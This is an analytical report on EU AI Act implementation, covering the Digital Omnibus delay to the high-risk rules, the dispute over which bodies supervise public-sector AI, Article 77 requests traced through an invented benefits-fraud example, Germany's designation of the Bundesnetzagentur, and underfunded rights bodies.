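Reichel's March 2026 slides gave August 2026 as the start date for the rules on listed high-risk uses. That was correct at the time, but the Digital Omnibus changed the date when it took effect on 27 July 2026.

| Systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| New systems for listed uses, such as benefits and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
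| Older high-risk systems for public authorities, if their design does not change significantly | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |
| Older AI components of the EU's large migration and security databases | 31 December 2030 | 31 December 2030 |

The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month. The missing standards are a good reason to give providers more time, but a weaker reason to delay the impact assessment, which relies on a questionnaire rather than a technical standard. An office does, however, need its supplier's documentation to complete the assessment.

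The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the high-risk rules demand too much and that the Omnibus delayed them instead of fixing them. In her foreword to FRA's 2025 report, the agency's director, Sirpa Rautio, by contrast, warned against weakening protection and urged authorities to prepare regardless of any delay. Her case is stronger for public bodies, whose duty to respect people's rights does not depend on the Act.

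The new date also has an awkward effect on purchases. If the benefits office starts using a newly launched fraud tool in November 2027, it has until August 2030 to comply, as long as the tool's design does not change significantly, but if the same tool first comes onto the market in January 2028, the duties apply at once. The European Parliament and Council made clear that later copies of an older model share its grace period, so an office could buy one after December 2027 and still have until 2030 to comply.

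The Act's right to an explanation was not postponed, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them does not apply to listed uses until December 2027, so claimants probably cannot rely on the right before then.

The Act's longest deadline is for AI components of the EU's large databases, which include the Visa Information System and Eurodac, the store of asylum seekers' fingerprints. Components put into service before August 2027 have until the end of 2030 to comply. The Commission's original draft would have exempted older components indefinitely unless a change in the databases' own legislation significantly altered them. The databases are linked and operate under separate laws, so adapting them will take time. In the meantime, travellers and asylum seekers will have fewer of the Act's protections than people whose cases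 go through newer systems.

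## Who should oversee public-sector AI, and with what powers and money

Once the benefits office has finished its impact assessment, it must send the results to the market surveillance authority, which governments have some choice in designating. During the negotiation, the Commission and the Council wanted to rely on product inspectors, data protection authorities wanted the role themselves, and equality and human rights bodies wanted more power to intervene. FRA cared less about which body did the work than whether it had independence, money and knowledge of fundamental rights.

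### Product inspectors or rights specialists

The Commission and the Council treated the Act as product law. Authorities that inspect machinery or medical devices know how to read technical files, and they can take a faulty product off the market before it harms more people. A discrimination case usually starts after the harm and may help only the person who brings it. The Commission's 2021 draft therefore left enforcement to market surveillance authorities chosen by each government. For police and migration systems, a government could pick the data protection authority or the body that already supervised the police or migration service. The draft required these authorities to be impartial but did not require them to be fully independent of the government.

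Data protection authorities argued that they were better placed, because they already supervised many of the same systems and EU law guaranteed their independence. In its opinion *Stellungnahme 44/2023 zu dem Vorschlag für ein Gesetz über künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDSB in German) repeated a 2021 call to make them the national AI supervisors and cited its own experience with AI in asylum and policing. Their argument is weaker for systems that may fall outside data protection law, such as software that predicts crime by neighbourhood.

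During the 2023 trilogues, Equinet and ENNHRI, the European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions, lobbied for their members to have a stronger position in the oversight system, though not to run it. In *Ensuring European AI that Protects and Promotes Equality for All*, Equinet asked that equality bodies be able to require corrective action, or the withdrawal or recall of a product, when they found a risk of discrimination. Supervisors would also have to consult equality bodies on discrimination complaints and help them understand technical documents. Otherwise, Equinet warned, a supervisor and an equality body might reach contradictory findings about the same AI system.

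In a joint statement for more than 60 national institutions, Equinet and ENNHRI also asked for the right to complain to supervisors in their own name, without an identifiable victim, because people often do not know that AI has affected them. They added that cooperation would need resources.

FRA's 2020 report recommended making better use of existing bodies, including data protection authorities, equality bodies, human rights institutions, ombuds institutions and consumer protection bodies. It did not choose a single supervisor. It called for extra money to train and diversify these bodies' staff, and said they needed enough powers and expertise to prevent violations and support the people affected. It did not specify whether those powers should include ordering an office to stop using a system, as Equinet wanted.

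The 2025 report on high-risk AI led FRA to much the same position. In slides from that December, FRA (2025) called for independent oversight bodies with enough resources and expertise in fundamental rights, because its research had shown the limits of self-assessment.

The benefits case would require both product expertise and rights expertise. A product inspector can check that the supplier measured the tool's error rate, but might not ask whether an uneven rate amounts to illegal discrimination. An equality lawyer would ask that, but might not be able to tell from a technical file whether the supplier tested for it properly.

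### What the Act requires of supervisors

Article 70 requires each member state to have at least one market surveillance authority. These authorities must be independent and have adequate money, equipment and permanent staff with expertise in fundamental rights as well as AI, data protection and cybersecurity. Governments must report to the Commission every two years on whether these resources are adequate.

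This is close to what FRA wanted, but it does not cover the rights bodies that use Article 77. Two EU directives adopted in 2024 separately guarantee resources for equality bodies, but EU law has no equivalent for human rights institutions.

Article 74(8) requires the supervisor of AI in policing, migration, border control, the courts and elections to be the data protection authority or another authority that meets the same conditions of independence. This is stricter than the Commission's draft, but it does not give data protection authorities the exclusive role they wanted. The article does not cover benefits, so a government can choose an ordinary product regulator to supervise the fraud tool.

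The 2024 Act also gave the Commission's AI Office power to supervise some AI systems built on a model from the same provider. The 2026 amendments narrowed that power. According to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the office's role no longer covers systems that police, border authorities and the courts use, so national authorities will have to supervise those.

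FRA itself sits on the advisory forum, which advises the Commission and the member states' AI Board on matters such as technical standards. The forum's first meeting was due on 19 June 2026. FRA is one of five permanent members, alongside 174 others with two-year terms, according to FRA (2026). The seat gives the agency regular access to the people who implement the law, but no power over any particular AI system.

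### From a complaint to an Article 77 request

Suppose the woman who lost her housing benefit learns that several neighbours, who also moved from abroad, lost theirs after the tool gave them high scores. To get her money back, she must appeal through the ordinary benefits procedure. But she can also complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, as can any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act.

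An equality body can also complain under Article 85 without waiting for a victim, which meets part of the networks' demand. The authority must take complaints into account when it decides what to investigate. But Article 85 does not require it to rule on the woman's case or give her a right to go to court if it does nothing. Parliament's 2023 amendments included a right to challenge the authority's decision in court, which both the EDSB and Equinet supported.

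The woman also contacts the national equality body, which could proceed as follows under Article 77:

1. It checks that it may use the power. The tool must be high-risk, and the body's legal mandate must cover discrimination in benefits. If the supplier has used the filter to classify the tool as not high-risk, the body may first have to dispute that.
2. It requests the documents it needs, in accessible language and format. These could include the supplier's test results and instructions, and the office's impact assessment. The 2024 text allows a direct request, provided the body informs the market surveillance authority. In November 2025 the Commission proposed sending requests through that authority, which would collect any missing documents.
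3. If the documents do not show whether the office has violated anyone's rights, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. It must give reasons.
4. The authority must organise the test within a reasonable time and closely involve the equality body. The article sets no fixed deadline.

The Commission's proposed route would spare a small equality body a dispute with a reluctant supplier, but the body would depend on how quickly another authority worked.

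In the invented office, the tool wrongly flags 400 of the 9,800 honest claimants. Suppose the supplier's documents give only that overall figure, and the equality body asks for a test by country of birth. The test shows that the tool wrongly flagged 200 of the 1,960 honest claimants born abroad, or about 10%, and 200 of the other 7,840, or about 2.6%. An honest claimant born abroad is therefore four times as likely to face an investigation as one born in the country.

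That result does not prove illegal discrimination, since the office may have a justification, but it could be enough to make the office provide one in court. The woman could hardly have produced the result herself. However, she may not see the documents, because the equality body must keep what it receives confidential.

The equality body cannot use Article 77 to order the office to correct or switch off the tool. It has to persuade the market surveillance authority or use whatever powers national law gives it, such as bringing a discrimination case.

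| Power under the Act | Equality body | Market surveillance authority |
|---|---|---|
| See the required documentation | Yes, if its work requires it | Yes |
| See training data and source code | No | Yes, under certain conditions |
| Test the tool | Can request a test | Yes |
| Order changes or withdrawal | No | Yes |
| Fine the supplier | No | Yes |
| Fine the benefits office | No | Only if national law allows it |

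Under Article 79, the market surveillance authority must inform rights bodies and cooperate with them if it finds a risk to fundamental rights. Under Article 82, it can demand action even when a tool meets all the Act's requirements, but it must first consult the relevant rights body. The networks gained a right to be heard, but not the power to require corrective action.

There is a good argument for that division. If several bodies could each order a recall, a supplier might face conflicting instructions, and an office might have to stop paying benefits while the bodies argued. But the argument holds only if the supervisor acts on what the rights body finds. Otherwise, the rights body may have clear evidence of harm and no option but a slow court case.

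The Commission's 2021 draft already contained the right to see documents, so the networks did not win it during the negotiation. The requirement for accessible language is closer to what they asked for, since Equinet had warned that its members would be unable to cope with the technical complexity and volume of files.

For now, rights bodies have little to request, because most of the required documents need not exist until the postponed high-risk rules apply.

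### Germany's choice of supervisor

The German government's bill, *Drucksache 21/4594*, acknowledges that governments had to name their market surveillance authorities by 2 August 2025. Germany's law took effect almost a year later, after a dispute over the same question of whether overseers should have expertise in products or in rights.

The digital ministry wanted the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates energy, telecoms and other networks, to supervise most AI, including AI in policing and migration. In September 2025 the data protection authorities of the Länder, Germany's federal states, objected in *Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden* that the Act had already assigned the sensitive fields to them (Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörden der Länder, 2025). This overstates the Act, since Article 74(8) allows a different authority if it is equally independent.

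The government argued that data protection authorities focus mainly on fundamental rights and have no experience of product regulation. The federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) called this a problematic generalisation in the *Stellungnahme der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026), a statement to a parliamentary hearing that March. She pointed out that the Act uses the independence of data protection authorities as its benchmark for the most sensitive systems. By then she was mainly seeking firmer rules on cooperation, including binding guidelines from data protection authorities for the market surveillance authorities.

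Businesses had reason to prefer a single regulator, since a company selling the same tool to several states might otherwise get a different answer in each. Kilian (2026), in *Stellungnahme KI VO*, told the same hearing that effective enforcement required consistent supervision. The KI Bundesverband, an AI industry association, welcomed a specialised and technically competent supervisor in its *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026), saying this would give companies legal certainty.

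On 29 July 2026, the Bundesnetzagentur became Germany's general market surveillance authority and central complaints office under the AI Act (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). For policing, migration and justice, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) creates a chamber made up of the regulator's president and two vice-presidents. The chamber may not take instructions from anyone and reports to parliament every year.

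That satisfies the most obvious part of the independence requirement, but it is less clear that the chamber meets the other conditions. EU rules also require members of such an authority to have suitable experience, particularly in data protection, and the president and vice-presidents sit on the chamber because they run a network regulator. This seems a better legal objection than the claim that only data protection authorities could do the job.

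The chamber is also not allowed to review whether police met the conditions for using face recognition in an individual case. Outside the chamber's remit, the Bundesnetzagentur needs the finance ministry's agreement before it can enforce the Act against federal tax authorities. If they do not agree in time, the ministry takes over the case and would be supervising its own officials. That would not meet FRA's demand for independent oversight.

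The final law did give each German state the power to choose which bodies supervise AI in state and local authorities. The states' data protection authorities had called it unconstitutional for a federal regulator to supervise AI that state authorities use for their own tasks. Most German police forces belong to the states, so the states still have to settle much of the dispute about who supervises police AI.

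Local authorities also handle housing benefit, so in Germany the Bundesnetzagentur would probably pass the woman's complaint to her state's chosen authority. The Bundesnetzagentur would also have to forward it to any Article 77 body responsible for the matter. The law requires it to tell her about the first transfer, but not expressly about the second.

### New tasks without new money

Supervision will cost Germany an estimated €15.9 million a year at federal level and €33.1 million in the states, according to the Nationaler Normenkontrollrat (2026), which reviews the costs of draft laws. Moraht reported in *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* (August 2026) that the government planned no further posts in the regulator's department for digital services and platforms, despite its new tasks under the AI Act and other laws, and described the gap between its staff and its calculated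 needs as huge. So even an authority covered by Article 70's guarantee can be short of staff.

Rights bodies are in a weaker position. Member states had to publish lists of their Article 77 bodies by 2 November 2024. According to Paolucci's *Fundamental Rights Authorities and the AI Act*, many did so at least in part, but Italy did not. Being listed does not bring any money. In a speech in Venice in April 2026, FRA's director, Sirpa Rautio, said that many bodies had received the role without extra resources. She also announced that FRA planned to meet with Article 77 bodies in the autumn to discuss their problems and best practices (FRA, 2026).

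FRA's *The contribution of national fundamental rights bodies* (2026), submitted to the Commission that June, describes a wider pattern of governments expanding these bodies' tasks but not their budgets. It cites Unia, the Belgian equality body, whose budget the federal government agreed in 2025 to cut by 25%. Unia was one of the bodies best prepared for the Act, since one of its legal advisers chaired ENNHRI's working group on AI.

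Article 77 creates a power and not a duty, but a body that cannot afford to use it will still receive complaints about AI. The power will not help the woman in the example if nobody has time to read the files. FRA wants enough money for each new task, so that AI work does not displace a body's existing work. It also proposes a dedicated EU budget line, not tied to performance targets or competitive applications, to pay these bodies for contributing to EU work.

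The submission is good evidence that rights bodies are short of resources in general. It does not estimate what AI cases will cost, which is hard to know before the first Article 77 requests. A discrimination case that needs a statistician and a software engineer will probably cost much more than one about a rejected job application.

Data protection authorities have similar difficulties. FRA's *Stronger awareness and resources needed for effective data protection in law enforcement* (October 2026) found that they, like police and prosecutors, need clearer guidance, training and more resources to apply the existing data protection rules for policing. This weakens the authorities' claim to be ready for the AI Act, though it does not show that a product regulator would do better.

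Some preparation has begun. FRA presented its findings on impact assessments to ENNHRI's working group in September 2024, according to FRA's *ENNHRI AI Working Group meets*. At a conference in Brussels that December, the Oxford researcher Brent Mittelstadt was due to present a guide for equality bodies on using the Act to investigate bias. The programme that Equinet published also lists Reichel on a panel about how the Act could live up to its potential, with a member of the European Parliament, Norway's equality ombud and a campaigner from the digital rights group Access Now. There is no known record of what he said there, so the calls for better-funded oversight bodies can be attributed to FRA and its director, but not to Reichel personally.
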